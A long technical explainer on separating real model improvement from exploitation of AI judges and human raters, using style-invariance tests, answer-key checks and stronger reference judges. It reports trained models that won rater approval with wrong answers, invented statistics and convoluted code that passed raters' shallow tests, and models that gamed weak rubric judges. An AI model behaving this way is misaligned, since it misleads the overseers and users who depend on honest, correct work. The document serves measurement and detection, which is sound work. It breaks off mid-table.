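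Small changes are hardest to catch this way. Changing 200 grams of butter to 800 ruins a recipe but leaves nearly every word in place. Laban and colleagues wrote a separate comparison program for each type of document because general-purpose measures, including GPT-5.4 as a judge, captured at most a quarter of the variation in their scores.

Akter and colleagues tried the test on models trained for four tasks, including summarisation and following instructions. Three people annotated 1,200 cases, about 17% of which involved gaming. The paper reports that the annotators considered 74.2% of the flagged cases gaming (the test's precision) and that the test flagged 78.6% of all gaming cases (its recall). At those rates, the test would correctly flag about 161 of 205 gaming cases and wrongly flag 56 others.

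In the detailed results, these two figures are for summarisation with GPT-4 as the judge, and the overall figures are 71.7% and 75.2%. The figures also describe a combination of three detectors. One is the stress test, another tracks the correlation between the judge's scores and human ratings, and the third looks for invalid reasoning behind right answers. Removing the stress test lowers F1, a score that balances precision and recall, from 0.734 to 0.694, so the rewrites help, but the other two detectors do nearly as well without them.

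Over ten checkpoints of training on summaries, the correlation between GPT-4's scores and human ratings fell from 0.84 to 0.61. With a Llama model as the judge, it fell from 0.79 to 0.58. Exploitation would produce such a fall, but so would answers becoming more alike in quality. If the judge's random error stayed the same and the spread in true quality halved, the correlation would also drop from 0.84 to about 0.61. Here exploitation is the more likely explanation, because people's preference for the trained model declined later in training.

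### Trying G on the published cases

Akter and colleagues describe one case of gaming and one of real improvement. Putting their sensitivities into the formula, and ignoring the tiny ε, gives:

| Answer | Judge's score | Human score | Δfmt | Δcnt | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repetitive, with many bullets and headings | 8.2 | 5.1 | 0.31 | −0.12 | 1.63 |
| Clear and concise | 8.1 | 7.9 | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0.35 |

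The test flags the repetitive answer and clears the concise one, which agrees with the human scores. But the formula can give values outside its stated range of 0 to 1, and it becomes unstable whenever the two sensitivities nearly cancel. If Δcnt for the repetitive answer had been −0.30, G would have been 31. At −0.32, G would have been −31, and the test would have cleared the answer even though it depended just as much on its format.

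G also doesn't show whether a formatting change raised or lowered scores. During training on summaries, adding bullets and headings raised scores by 0.23 on average and paraphrasing lowered them by 0.08. Both sensitivities measure falls in score, so Δfmt is −0.23, Δcnt is +0.08 and G is 1.53. Reversing both signs gives the same G. But an answer that loses points when its bullets are removed may well have exploited the judge's preference for bullets, whereas one that would score higher with bullets has not. Developers should look at the two sensitivities separately and use G only as a prompt to investigate.

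A more basic problem is that the content variants may not change the content. They have to pass the same meaning checks as the format variants, so a paraphrase that passes says much the same thing in different words. Δcnt then mostly measures sensitivity to wording. A nearly perfect judge might ignore wording and have only a slight format bias, with Δfmt at 0.01. Its Δcnt would be zero for every answer, so G would be close to 1 and the test would flag even excellent answers.

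Measuring sensitivity to content requires changing what the answer says, for example by deleting the drug warning from the medical answer or replacing `dict.fromkeys` with `set` in the Python one. If the judge's score hardly changes, it depends little on whether the answer is right.

### Training on pairs that differ in substance

*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) uses changes of this kind to train reward models. Its method, Crome, uses a language model to list the qualities that matter for a question, such as factual accuracy, and then to rewrite an answer so that it is better or worse in one of them. The reward model learns to prefer the better version.

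Crome also trains the reward model on ties. It attaches two answers to an unrelated question, such as two answers about sourdough to a question about income tax. Neither should score higher, even if one has a more attractive layout. Training the reward model to score such pairs equally discourages it from rewarding presentation, and nobody has to list the surface features or edit them.

On RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, a model trained this way from Gemma 2 9B chose the better answer 87.8% of the time, compared with 81.2% for ordinary training and 82.5% for an earlier method for removing such biases. Most of the improvement came from questions about safety and reasoning. The model also did better on 21 of the 23 kinds of alteration in reWordBench, which changes the wording of test items but not their meaning.

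Srivastava and colleagues also tried using paraphrases as ties, but warn that paraphrasing can accidentally change the content. In another variant, they rewrote the losing answer to contain the winner's content in the loser's style, much like the swap between old and new systems. This variant did best on reWordBench, while the one using unrelated questions did best on RewardBench.

A developer could quickly check an existing evaluator by pairing both systems' answers with an unrelated question. If the evaluator still prefers the new system's answers 60% of the time, it is probably responding to presentation. The size of that preference may be different when the answers fit the question, because content can then also affect the evaluator's choice.

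### Putting both systems into one style

The invariance definition counts as competence the lead that survives when both systems' answers appear in one plain style. To measure it, researchers can have one model rewrite all the answers in that style, then repeat the comparison. This needs a control, because rewriting can repair mistakes or lose details. In the control, the same model rewrites both systems' answers but keeps each answer's own length, layout and tone. For the new model that won 62% of its comparisons, the results might be:

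| Version that evaluators see | Win rate | Lead over 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Original answers | 62% | 12 points |
| Rewritten, each in its own style | 60% | 10 points |
| Rewritten in one plain style | 55% | 5 points |

Two points disappear when the model rewrites the answers at all, perhaps because it corrects some of the old system's errors. Another five disappear when the styles match, and those five are the best estimate of how much presentation contributed. Without the control, the developer would have estimated seven.

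With 1,000 comparisons for each version, chance could move the difference between two win rates by about four points either way, so a drop of five points would barely exceed what chance could produce. With 4,000 comparisons for each version, that margin would shrink to about two points. Using the same prompts for every version also helps, since some prompts favour one system in all of them.

The result depends on the chosen style. Plain paragraphs may hide the merits of an answer that needs a table or code, so the comparison is worth repeating in a richer format. If the new system leads by 5 points in plain text and 9 in the richer format, the richer format helps its content more than the old system's.

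A lead that remains after answers are rewritten in a common style can still come from the evaluator's errors. Mahbub and Feng (2025) found this in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, a study of LLM judges' preference for their own answers. Five models answered reading-comprehension questions with known answers and then judged each other's work. The study focused on cases where the judge's own answer was wrong and its rival's was right. Replacing just two words in the judge's answer with synonyms made the judge less likely to choose it.

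Mahbub and Feng then had the judge paraphrase its rival's answer, so that both answers were in the judge's style. They expected the judge's preference for its own answer to shrink further, but it grew. They think that once the styles matched, the judge chose the answer it agreed with. A developer who attributed all of the lead that remained after rewriting to competence would be giving the model credit for the judge's mistaken beliefs.

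Mahbub and Feng also checked whether their changes had damaged the answers. They showed the same answers, before and after the synonym changes, to judges that had no answer of their own in the comparison. These judges' preferences moved much less than those of judges that did, which suggests that the changes had not simply made the answers worse. In a separate experiment with code, Mahbub and Feng restyled programs and confirmed that they still behaved like the originals on every test case. Such tests give a much firmer guarantee than a similarity score, and developers can use them whenever the answer is a program.

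When a question has a very short answer, the model can keep everything else identical. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) describes having GPT-4.1 write two replies in one model's style that match word for word except for a marked phrase containing the answer. This suits a question about which statement is true, but not a page of medical advice, because no single phrase contains all of the advice.

### When content and style will not separate

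In *Causal Inference with Unstructured Treatments*, Wibisono and Wang (2026) tried to train a system to separate content from style. They had a Llama model write two variants of each of 20,000 news headlines, one with the same content in a different style and one with the same style but different content. They then trained the system to divide each headline's embedding into a content part and a style part, from which it could reconstruct the original.

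The system reconstructed text well but separated style from content poorly. The style part had mostly learned grammatical structure. When the system combined the content of "Court rules NY Democrats gerrymandered district boundaries" with the style of a headline about cash aid in Togo, it produced "NYC: Democratic Policy Delivers to Neighborhoods in New York City", turning a report of a court ruling against a party into praise for its policies.

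The method did better on short restaurant reviews that a model had generated to a fixed pattern. Wibisono and Wang rewrote ten of them in 100 different styles each, and nine kept their original positive or negative sentiment on average. The exception was a complaint about over-salted chicken, which became favourable. Existing tools also have trouble separating style from content. Two published style embeddings, which are supposed to leave out the topic, still revealed whether a sentence was about food or drink at least 96% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

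Style and content are hard to separate partly because the boundary between them depends on the purpose. Researchers often treat sentiment as style, but Wibisono and Wang point out that making a positive text negative can change the information it conveys. In one of the RATE examples, making a sentence about vegetables more negative turned "popular choices" into "unpopular choices". Any change in the score may then reflect the new claim as well as the new tone.

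Their method also assumes that any content can be written in any style. This is roughly true of headings but not of confidence, because "this drug may interact with warfarin" and "this drug interacts with warfarin" are different claims. *Who Wrote It Is Not Enough* (2026) prompts a model to preserve the content of a peer-review comment fully while removing every "modal hedge", such as "may" or "might". These instructions conflict whenever the reviewer's doubt is part of the criticism.

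Most surface features have a part that an editor can change safely and a part that belongs to the content:

| Feature | Change that keeps the claims | Change that alters them |
|---|---|---|
| Layout | Removing bold text | Merging numbered steps so that their order is lost |
| Length | Deleting a repeated sentence | Deleting a warning |
| Warmth | Deleting "Great question!" | Deleting "Your business plan is sound" |
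| Confidence | Replacing "perhaps" with "possibly" | Replacing "may" with "will" |
| Citations | Changing how a reference is set out | Removing a source or inventing one |

A simple program can make many of the layout changes, such as removing bold text, without the risk of a language model altering the wording. For the other changes, a person should compare a sample of originals and rewrites claim by claim, since readers can easily overlook a missing condition when the rewrite is fluent.

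Akter and colleagues found that restyling misses most exploitation that lies in what an answer claims. Used alone, their restyling stress test caught 76.4% of gaming that depended on format, but only 18.3% of fabricated citations, 14.2% of confident falsehoods and 11.7% of cases where the model agreed with the user to please them. Detecting those takes someone who knows whether the claims are true.

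## Checking human approval against correct answers

The most direct test of a rated gain uses questions with known answers. Researchers ask raters, who can't see the answer key, whether each system's answers are right. They then check the ratings against the key to find how much of a rise in approval came from correct answers and how much from incorrect ones.

Wen and colleagues ran the best-known test of this kind. Their human study is a good example of how to make the measurement, although later work has cast serious doubt on the training behind it.

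### Two tasks and 45 raters

The first task used QuALITY, a set of reading-comprehension questions about passages of around 5,000 tokens. For each question, the researchers kept only the correct answer and the most tempting wrong one, and the model had to pick one and argue for it. The second task used APPS, a set of programming problems. A program counted as correct only if it passed every test for its problem (34 on average).

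The researchers started with 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 and Deepseek-Coder. They trained the reading model in two runs, one using a task-specific reward model fitted to people's verdicts on arguments like these, and the other using a general reward model fitted to Chatbot Arena votes. For programming, they had too few human verdicts to fit a reward model, so they modeled the training score on how raters checked programs. Raters in a pilot wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so a program scored 1 if it passed the two easiest APPS tests and 0 otherwise. This score correlated with human verdicts at 0.59, nearly as high as the 0.63 correlation between two people's verdicts.

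The researchers hired 45 freelancers to judge the reading answers and 20 students to judge the programs, then dropped those who did badly on ten practice items, for example by agreeing with every argument. That left 35 freelancers and ten students. For each task, the researchers sampled 250 questions, and the raters judged answers from before and after training. Raters had 3 minutes for a reading answer, with the passage in front of them, and 10 minutes for a program, which they could run on their own tests. They did not know which model had written an answer, and nobody judged the same question twice.

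Raters gave their confidence that the answer was right as 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100%. Anything above 50% counted as approval, so "unsure" counted as rejection.

### Where the extra approval came from

Approval rose in all three runs, while correctness barely improved or fell slightly:

| | Reading, general reward model | Reading, task-specific reward model | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval | +9.4 points | +6.0 points | +14.3 points |
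| Raters' error rate | 40.8% → 48.2% | 42.9% → 58.5% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| False approval rate, on questions both models got wrong | 46.7% → 70.2% | 41.0% → 65.1% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The approval identity can split these gains. Let a be the approval rate, e the raters' error rate and c the share of correct answers. As before, T and F are the true and false approval rates, so a = cT + (1 − c)F. Raters make an error when they reject a right answer or approve a wrong one, so

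e = c(1 − T) + (1 − c)F.

Adding the two equations removes T, and subtracting them removes F, which gives

F = (a + e − c) / (2(1 − c)),

T = (a − e + c) / (2c).

Half of each numerator is also useful by itself. The share of all answers that are wrong and approved is (a + e − c)/2, and the share that are right and approved is (a − e + c)/2. In the run with the general reward model, approval rose by 9.4 points, errors rose by 7.4 and Wen and colleagues report a 1.8-point fall in correctness. The changes are therefore

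wrong and approved: (9.4 + 7.4 + 1.8) / 2 = +9.3 points,

right and approved: (9.4 − 7.4 − 1.8) / 2 = +0.1 points.

Almost the whole gain came from wrong answers that raters accepted. The other two runs look similar. If correctness did not change, the share of programs that were wrong but approved rose by about 14.4 points, while the share that were correct and approved stayed level. With the task-specific reward model, the share of wrong but approved answers rose by 10.8 points and the share of correct and approved answers fell by 4.8. For each point that correctness improved, the change in the wrong but approved share would be half a point lower and the change in the correct and approved share half a point higher.

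In the general run, about 52% of answers were correct before training and 50% after. At those levels, the false approval rate (F) must have risen by about 17 points and the true approval rate (T) by 2 or 3, whatever their starting values. In the earlier decomposition, the rise in F then contributes about 8 points of the gain and the rise in T about 1, while the drop in correctness subtracts a fraction of a point. The gap between T and F fell from about 18 points to about 4, so raters had almost lost the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones.

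The published false approval rates rose by more than 17 points in this run, from 46.7% to 70.2%, because they cover only questions that both models got wrong. They can't go into the identity, but they rule out the benign explanation that F rose only because the trained model had corrected its obvious mistakes.

The rise in false approval is also statistically stronger than the gain in overall approval. The sample contained roughly 100 questions that both models got wrong, so chance could move the difference between two false-approval rates by about 13 points. All three increases were larger than that. If each answer received one verdict, chance could move the difference in overall approval by about 9 points, or more after the reweighting described below, so the 6.0-point gain could be luck and the 9.4-point gain is borderline.

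### How wrong answers got past the raters

Raters took as much care judging the trained models as the starting ones. On the reading task, they used the full three minutes with both models. On the programming task, they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests. Still, between 71% and 90% of raters, depending on the run, made more mistakes with the trained model than with the starting one.

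Raters had three minutes, which is too short to read a 5,000-token passage, so they had to rely on the model's argument. Both models invented evidence, but the starting model's inventions were sometimes nonsense or supported the other option. The trained model's arguments were more consistent. In one case, it supported a wrong answer about open-access publishing with made-up statistics, and the rater cited those statistics as the reason for agreeing.

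The trained model's wrong programs often passed every test the rater wrote. In one example, its program passed 26.8% of the official tests, while the starting model's program passed 58.3%. The rater caught the starting model's error on the first test but missed the trained model's. The trained model also wrote more tangled code with fewer helper functions, so raters couldn't follow the logic and had to rely on their tests.

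We would expect this from a reward for passing two easy tests. The raters' own habits were close enough to that rule that a program written to satisfy it also won their approval.

### When correctness rises and approval does not

Wen and colleagues also trained models on the answer key and had people judge 160 of the questions. Correctness rose on both tasks, but approval rose only slightly or fell. False approval increased much less than in the main runs. On the reading task, the reward depended only on the chosen option, so training did nothing to improve the arguments. Raters found them unconvincing and often chose "unsure", which counted as rejection. A developer who looked only at approval would have preferred the models trained on the flawed rewards.

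Answers can also become harder to judge even when the model isn't rewarded for pleasing raters. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a model from the GPT-4 family on grade-school mathematics and rewarded it only for correct final answers. Its accuracy rose, but its solutions grew longer, worked through the same problem in several ways and eventually became largely unintelligible. People who had 45 seconds to judge each solution became slower and less accurate.

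A rise in the raters' error rate is weak evidence of exploitation, because the rate also rises when raters reject correct answers that they can't follow. In that case, the ratings understate the improvement. The formulas for F and T show whether the new errors are approvals of wrong answers or rejections of correct ones.

To keep a model's solutions easy for people to judge, Kirchner and colleagues rewarded it for solutions that were correct and that also convinced a much smaller model, which they trained to tell right solutions from wrong ones. People found the resulting solutions as easy to judge as those from before this training. The solutions were also correct more often than before, but less often than with training for correctness alone. The researchers call this loss of accuracy a "legibility tax".

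### The missing story

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll set out to build on the study by Wen and colleagues and found faults in its training code, which they describe in ICLR Blogposts. The reading model received only the first few hundred tokens of each story. Using GPT-4o as a judge, they estimated that the shortened stories lacked the information needed to answer about 86 to 88% of the questions. The reward models received only the question, the two options and the model's argument. Without the story, they could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it.

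They found the fault after noticing an odd pattern. When they repeated the original training, their models chose the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time. The published starting model already chose B in 88.5% of cases. A model that isn't given the relevant part of the story has little basis for choosing between the options, but it can still learn to write a better argument for whichever letter it picks.

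They then gave the full story to both the policy and the general reward model, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, which can read much longer texts, and asked for the reasoning before the answer. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original setup it had fallen from about 52% to 50%.

To test the story's effect, the researchers kept the new model and prompts but again shortened the policy's stories and hid them from the reward model. Accuracy stayed close to chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. Access to the full story therefore explains most of the improvement in accuracy. Either the new model or the new prompts removed the small decline seen in the original run, but the researchers did not test which.

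Chandna and colleagues also report the original team's reply that the flaws in the reward models are part of the design. The team argues that real raters have limited time and information and cannot check a long article for every answer. It adds that shortened inputs are common in training software, and that many companies may lack the computing power to train on long texts.

The argument about raters has some merit, since Chatbot Arena voters rarely check a source. But the raters in this study had the passage and could at least search it for a quotation, which the reward models could not do. The argument also doesn't justify hiding most of the story from the policy, because an assistant that answers questions about a document has normally read it.

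The reanalysis did not repeat the human study, so nobody knows how raters would have judged the corrected model's wrong answers. It included retraining in only one of the three settings. For programming, the researchers found that the training code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code, but they did not measure how much this mattered. They accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people, and doubt only that the original experiment shows how strong the effect is in ordinary training.

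The original verdicts are still valid for those particular models. People did approve more of their wrong answers, and the approval identity attributes the gain correctly. We can't tell from the experiment how often ordinary training produces such a gain, because a policy that isn't given what it needs to answer correctly can only learn to persuade. That explanation may need a slight qualification, because training on the answer key raised correctness in the reading task in Wen and colleagues' control run. If that run used the same shortened stories, some improvement was possible, and a large part of the problem was that the reward models couldn't tell right answers from wrong ones.

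Before blaming training for a rise in false approval, a developer should check that the system had the information it needed to answer correctly. One way is to give an expert exactly the input the system received and see whether the expert can find the answer. The developer should check the reward model's input in the same way. Information can easily go missing by accident, for example when a long contract exceeds the model's input limit and the software drops the second half without warning.

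### Explanations that help and explanations that persuade

Later studies have mostly kept the AI's answers fixed and changed what people see alongside them. This says nothing about training, but it does show which kinds of explanation raise T and which raise F. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, gave high-school graduates difficult science and mathematics problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. Each person judged eight answers from the model DeepSeek R1, four of them right and four wrong, and earned a bonus for every correct judgement. There were 25 people in each of five groups:

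| What participants saw | Right answers approved (T) | Wrong answers approved (F) | T − F |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 |
| Answer and an argument for it | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 |
| Answer and a summary of the model's reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 |
| Answer and the model's full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 |
| Answer and arguments for and against it | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 |

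Half the answers were right in every group, so approval differed between groups only because raters approved different shares of the right and wrong answers. Adding a one-sided argument raised approval by 8.7 points, with 6.8 coming from greater approval of right answers and 1.9 from greater approval of wrong ones. This pattern is very different from the one in Wen and colleagues' study.

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning traces and one-sided arguments persuade people without informing them, and that only the two-sided explanation helped, but their figures support a milder conclusion. Showing the full reasoning raised T by nearly 15 points and left F unchanged, so people distinguished right from wrong answers as well as they did with the two-sided explanation. Even the summary raised T and lowered F. Each rate comes from only about 100 judgements, so a difference between groups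 could be off by about 13 points by chance, and none of the differences in F is clearly distinguishable from chance.

More worryingly for anyone who relies on helpfulness scores, participants did not judge answers more accurately when they found the explanation more helpful. In 83.0% of cases, they said the one-sided argument helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer, compared with 56.5% for the full reasoning, but they judged answers no better with the one-sided argument. When they found the full reasoning helpful, they approved 86.7% of the answers and judged 55.8% correctly, compared with 35.6% and 66.7% when they found it unhelpful.

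Other experiments also found that explanations can change how much people rely on AI without improving their judgement. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), the type of explanation affected how often people followed the AI's predictions but had no detectable effect on their accuracy. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found that explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, while clickable sources raised reliance on right answers and lowered it on wrong ones. People also relied less on wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself, which fits Wen and colleagues' observation that the arguments raters accepted were the more consistent ones.

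### Sorting pairwise votes by correctness

Developers can also check votes they already have against correct answers. *Who Defines "Best"?* (2026) used two language models to check the answers in arena votes on mathematics questions. In 23% of comparisons, exactly one answer was right, and voters chose it only 74% of the time. In the remaining 77%, both answers were right or both were wrong, so something other than the correctness of the final answer decided the vote.

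The same sorting can answer the question about the developer whose new model won 62% of 1,000 comparisons. Suppose the questions all have known answers, and voters choose the right answer 74% of the time when only one is right:

| Which answer was right? | Comparisons | Wins for the new model | Wins with perfect raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the new model's | 120 | 89 | 120 |
| Only the old model's | 80 | 21 | 0 |
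| Both or neither | 800 | 510 | 400 |
| Total | 1,000 | 620 | 520 |

If raters had always chosen the right answer, and split their votes evenly when the two answers were equally correct, the new model would have won 52% of the votes, which is 2 points above an even split instead of 12. In the actual votes, 1 of the 12 points came from comparisons where only one answer was right, and the other 11 came from comparisons where the answers were equally correct.

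Exploitation accounts for only part of those 11 points. Two correct solutions can differ in how well they teach the method, and one wrong solution may be much closer to correct than another. A developer could have experts compare a sample of these pairs, especially those in which both answers were wrong. A system that wins most of those may have become better at hiding mistakes.

### Designing a test with an answer key

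The two systems should answer the same questions, and each rater should see any one question only once, because a second look makes errors easier to spot. Researchers should randomly assign the answers to raters and remove anything that identifies the system. A distinctive style can still reveal the system, so it is worth asking raters at the end to guess which one wrote each answer.

Any sample that deliberately includes extra wrong answers needs reweighting. Wen and colleagues sampled 100 questions that both models answered correctly, 100 that both answered incorrectly, and 50 that only one answered correctly. They then weighted the verdicts to match how often each kind of question occurred. Otherwise, the approval rate would have depended heavily on how many questions of each kind they had chosen.

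Palod and colleagues' main measure is "false trust", the share of approved answers that are wrong, which was 41.9% for people who saw the full reasoning. It differs from F and depends heavily on how often the AI is right. If the AI had been right 90% of the time and people had approved right and wrong answers at the same rates as in the study, false trust would have been only about 7%. In practice the approval rates might change too, since people who expect good answers may check them less carefully.

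The wording of the question also matters. In *Human-AI Interaction* (2026), a study of AI answers about digital circuits, students labelled a wrong answer as correct in 68% of their judgements. But the researchers had asked which model produced the correct answer, which implies that one did. Asking about each answer separately avoids this hint.

Raters' time limits should match how long people will spend when they use the system. A voter on a public website may spend one minute on an answer, while a programmer may spend an hour checking important code. Having raters judge the same answers under a short and a long limit shows whether the extra approval depends on raters being rushed. If F drops sharply with more time, careful users are better protected than the short test suggests.

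Raters also need a reason to look for errors. In the reading task, Wen and colleagues paid raters $3 for a correct verdict and $1.50 for an incorrect one. In the programming task, raters who gave a verdict with 100% confidence earned $9 if it was correct and $1 if it was incorrect. Those who gave 75% confidence earned $4 or $2, and those who answered "unsure" earned $2. If a rater's verdict has probability p of being correct, the expected payment is 1 + 8p dollars for claiming full confidence and 2 + 2p for claiming 75%. Full confidence pays better whenever p is above one sixth, so even a rater who was almost guessing would have earned more on average by claiming to be certain. The approval rates are still usable, because raters earned most by choosing the verdict they thought more likely. But the confidence ratings are hard to interpret, as the researchers acknowledge.

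A *proper scoring rule* pays raters most, on average, when they report what they really believe. One such rule pays 9 × (1 − (q − y)²) dollars, where q is the rater's stated probability that the answer is right, and y is 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. A rater who believes the probability is 60% can expect $6.84 for reporting 60% and $5.40 for reporting 100%.

Paid raters may still check more carefully than ordinary users, but researchers can measure the effect of payment. In *Confirmation bias* (2025), researchers told one group of people checking AI answers, but not another, about a £6 bonus for strategies that raised accuracy. Comparing AI with a human persuader can separate misplaced trust in AI from a general weakness for good arguments. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) uses this design, pairing some participants with GPT-5 and others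 with a human.

Researchers also need roughly 200 wrong answers from each system to measure a change in F to within about 10 points. For a system that is right 90% of the time, that means about 2,000 ordinary questions, or a smaller set chosen to be difficult. However, the answer key is more likely to contain mistakes on difficult questions. If a new system is right where the key is wrong, raters who correctly approve its answer will appear to have been fooled. Experts should therefore recheck the key wherever raters approve an answer from the new system that doesn't match it.

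Results from even a careful comparison apply only to tasks like those tested. Raters who overlook bugs in short programs may be good at spotting bad travel advice, or much worse at judging medical claims. Many everyday requests, such as help with a difficult letter, have no single correct answer to check ratings against.

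## Grading again with a stronger or differently instructed judge

When a request has no answer key, a developer can have a second evaluator that played no part in training grade the same answers. Real improvement should usually raise both evaluators' grades, while a trick that works only on the evaluator used in training should raise only that evaluator's grades. Education researchers have compared tests this way for decades, because teachers under pressure to raise scores on one test can do so without their pupils learning much more.

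### Two tests for the same pupils

In RAND's *The Validity of Gains in Scores on the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System* (1998), Daniel Koretz and Sheila Barron examined whether large gains on Kentucky's high-stakes state test reflected real learning or inflated scores. If Kentucky's fourth-graders had become better readers, their scores should also have risen on the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a federal test with no rewards or penalties. Education Week (2008) reports that between 1992 and 1994 their reading scores rose sharply on the state test but slipped slightly on NAEP. Koretz called the state-test gains "bogus".

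Teachers seem to have had a similar impression. In a survey by Koretz, Barron and colleagues (1996), *Perceived Effects of the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System (KIRIS)*, teachers attributed their schools' early gains much more to test preparation and familiarity with the test than to better knowledge or skills.

Klein, Hamilton and colleagues (2000) measured the same problem in *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?* They compared fourth-grade reading gains from 1994 to 1998 on the Texas state test and NAEP, in standard deviations. White pupils gained 0.31 on the state test but only 0.13 on NAEP. Black and Hispanic pupils gained more than white pupils on the state test, up to 0.49, but the NAEP gain for pupils of color was 0.15. Reading scores also rose nationally, so even the NAEP gain can't all be attributed to Texas's testing program.

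Pupils may not try hard on a test that doesn't count. Klein and colleagues argue that this should lower NAEP scores by about the same amount each year, so it shouldn't distort the change over time. But the second test can have other faults. *Ky.'s 1998 NAEP Gains Declared Statistically Significant* (Hoff, 1999) describes a dispute over whether a later rise in Kentucky's NAEP reading scores came from excluding pupils with disabilities. A researcher looked at how similar pupils had done on the state test and concluded that the rise was as large as first reported.

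Koretz, McCaffrey and Hamilton (2001) argue in *Toward a framework for validating gains under high-stakes conditions* that the usual ways of validating a test are inadequate for validating gains. A test may rank pupils well in its first year but mismeasure their progress once teachers have adapted to it. Similarly, an AI judge that a developer checked only on answers written before training can mismeasure how much the model has improved.

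### The same rubric with stronger judges

Scores on two tests can also diverge because the tests cover different things. Mahmoud and colleagues addressed this in rubric-based training by changing one part of the grading at a time. They kept the rubric and used stronger judges to find *verifier failure*, where the training judge credits criteria that an answer doesn't meet. They kept the strong judges and removed the rubric to find *rubric gaps*, where the rubric leaves out something that matters.

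Mahmoud and colleagues trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with GPT-4o-mini as the weak training judge and GPT-OSS-120B as the strong one. Their reference panel consisted of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. Every 25 training steps, they had the training judge and the panel grade the model's answers to 300 test prompts. The table gives the exploitation rate, the weighted share of the training judge's new credits since the last check that the whole panel rejects. It also gives the share of all criteria that each training judge credited against the panel's majority before training:

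| Subject and training judge | Wrongly credited before training | Exploitation rate during training |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine, weak | 10.3% | 39% → 65% |
| Science, weak | 19.8% | 63% → 75% |
| Medicine, strong | 4.8% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| Science, strong | 5.5% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

The weak judge was already wrongly crediting a fifth of all science criteria, which helps explain why the rate in science started so high. Larger models were no less prone to exploit the weak judge. For models with 14 or 32 billion parameters instead of 7 billion, the rate in medicine still started near 39% and rose by about 25 points.

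The researchers sorted 53,447 wrongly credited criteria by the kind of mistake. In 36%, the judge accepted only part of a compound requirement, such as two symptoms where the rubric required three. In 35%, it credited something the answer only implied, and in 29% it accepted a related idea or a mention of the right topic in place of the exact claim. The weak judge made about seven times as many mistakes as the strong one, but in almost the same proportions.

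As an outside check, the researchers tested the medical models on 1,000 conversations from HealthBench, a benchmark with rubrics written by physicians, using GPT-4.1 as the grader. Both models started at 0.214. The one trained with the weak judge peaked at 0.293 at step 200 and fell to 0.277 by step 450, still well above its starting score. The one trained with the strong judge reached 0.319 and finished at 0.316. The paper reports that the weak-judge model lost 25% of its gain after the peak, but the loss is 19% when calculated from the paper's detailed scores.

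### Why 65% is not the exploited share of the gain

An exploitation rate of 65% describes only the criteria credited in the latest 25 steps, so it doesn't mean that 65% of the improvement was fake. In the medical run with the weak judge, the panel's score rose from 0.246 before training to a peak of about 0.379 and was still 0.360 at step 450. By the panel's standard, the model had kept about 85% of its best gain.

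The rate can rise even when the model has learned no tricks. Suppose the answers fail to meet 700 of 1,000 criteria, and at each check the judge mistakenly credits a random 5% of those 700. About 33 criteria then gain a false credit they didn't have at the previous check, and about as many lose one, so these errors don't raise the score. Early in training, the model also learns to meet 60 more criteria, which makes the exploitation rate 33/93, or 35%. Later it learns to meet only 15 more, and the rate is 33/48, or 69%. The rate has almost doubled because the model is making fewer real gains.

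Random errors cancel out in the training score, so they can't explain why that score kept rising in the real runs with the weak judge after the panel's score had stopped rising. But they may account for part of the exploitation rate, including some of the 15 to 28% under the strong judge.

The rate can also miss exploitation. A criterion that the training judge has credited all along never counts as newly credited, even if the answers used to meet it and now only appear to. A credit counts as wrong only if all three reference judges reject it. Mahmoud and colleagues therefore call their rates lower bounds, but this assumes that the panel never unanimously rejects a criterion that the answer meets.

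To split a whole gain, a developer should have all the judges grade both the old and the new system and compare the totals. With invented figures:

| Share of criteria | Old system | New system | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credited by the training judge | 40% | 60% | +20 |
| Credited and confirmed by the reference judges | 30% | 36% | +6 |
| Credited but rejected by the reference judges | 10% | 24% | +14 |

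Here 14 of the 20 points come from credits that the reference judges reject. The calculation is the same as with an answer key, but uses the reference judges' verdicts instead.

*Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also compares trained models with their starting point, using models that answer questions about images. It takes the answers that earn a higher training score than the starting model's answer to the same question, and calculates the share that a larger model classifies as reward hacking. This avoids counting credits that come and go during training, but a tiny rise in score counts as much as a large one.

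Because three frontier judges are expensive to run at every checkpoint, Mahmoud and colleagues also devised a check that uses only the model in training. They put the rubric in its prompt and sample ten answers to each question. The *self-internalization gap* is the average log-probability per token that the model gives these answers without the rubric, minus the average with it. The closer the gap is to zero, the more the model's ordinary answers resemble those it writes with the rubric. The gap closely followed the panel's score in all four runs (correlations of 0.91 to 0.97) and stopped improving midway through training when the judge was weak. It can help a developer decide when to stop training, but it doesn't measure how much of a gain is exploitation or show what the rubric omits.

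### The same judges without the rubric

In the medical run with the strong training judge, the panel compared the trained model's answers with the original model's on 500 prompts. With the rubric, the judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts. Without it, they preferred the original on 78.4%. They saw each pair in both orders and rated the answers from 1 to 7:

| Quality | Original model | Trained model | Change |
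|---|---|---|---|
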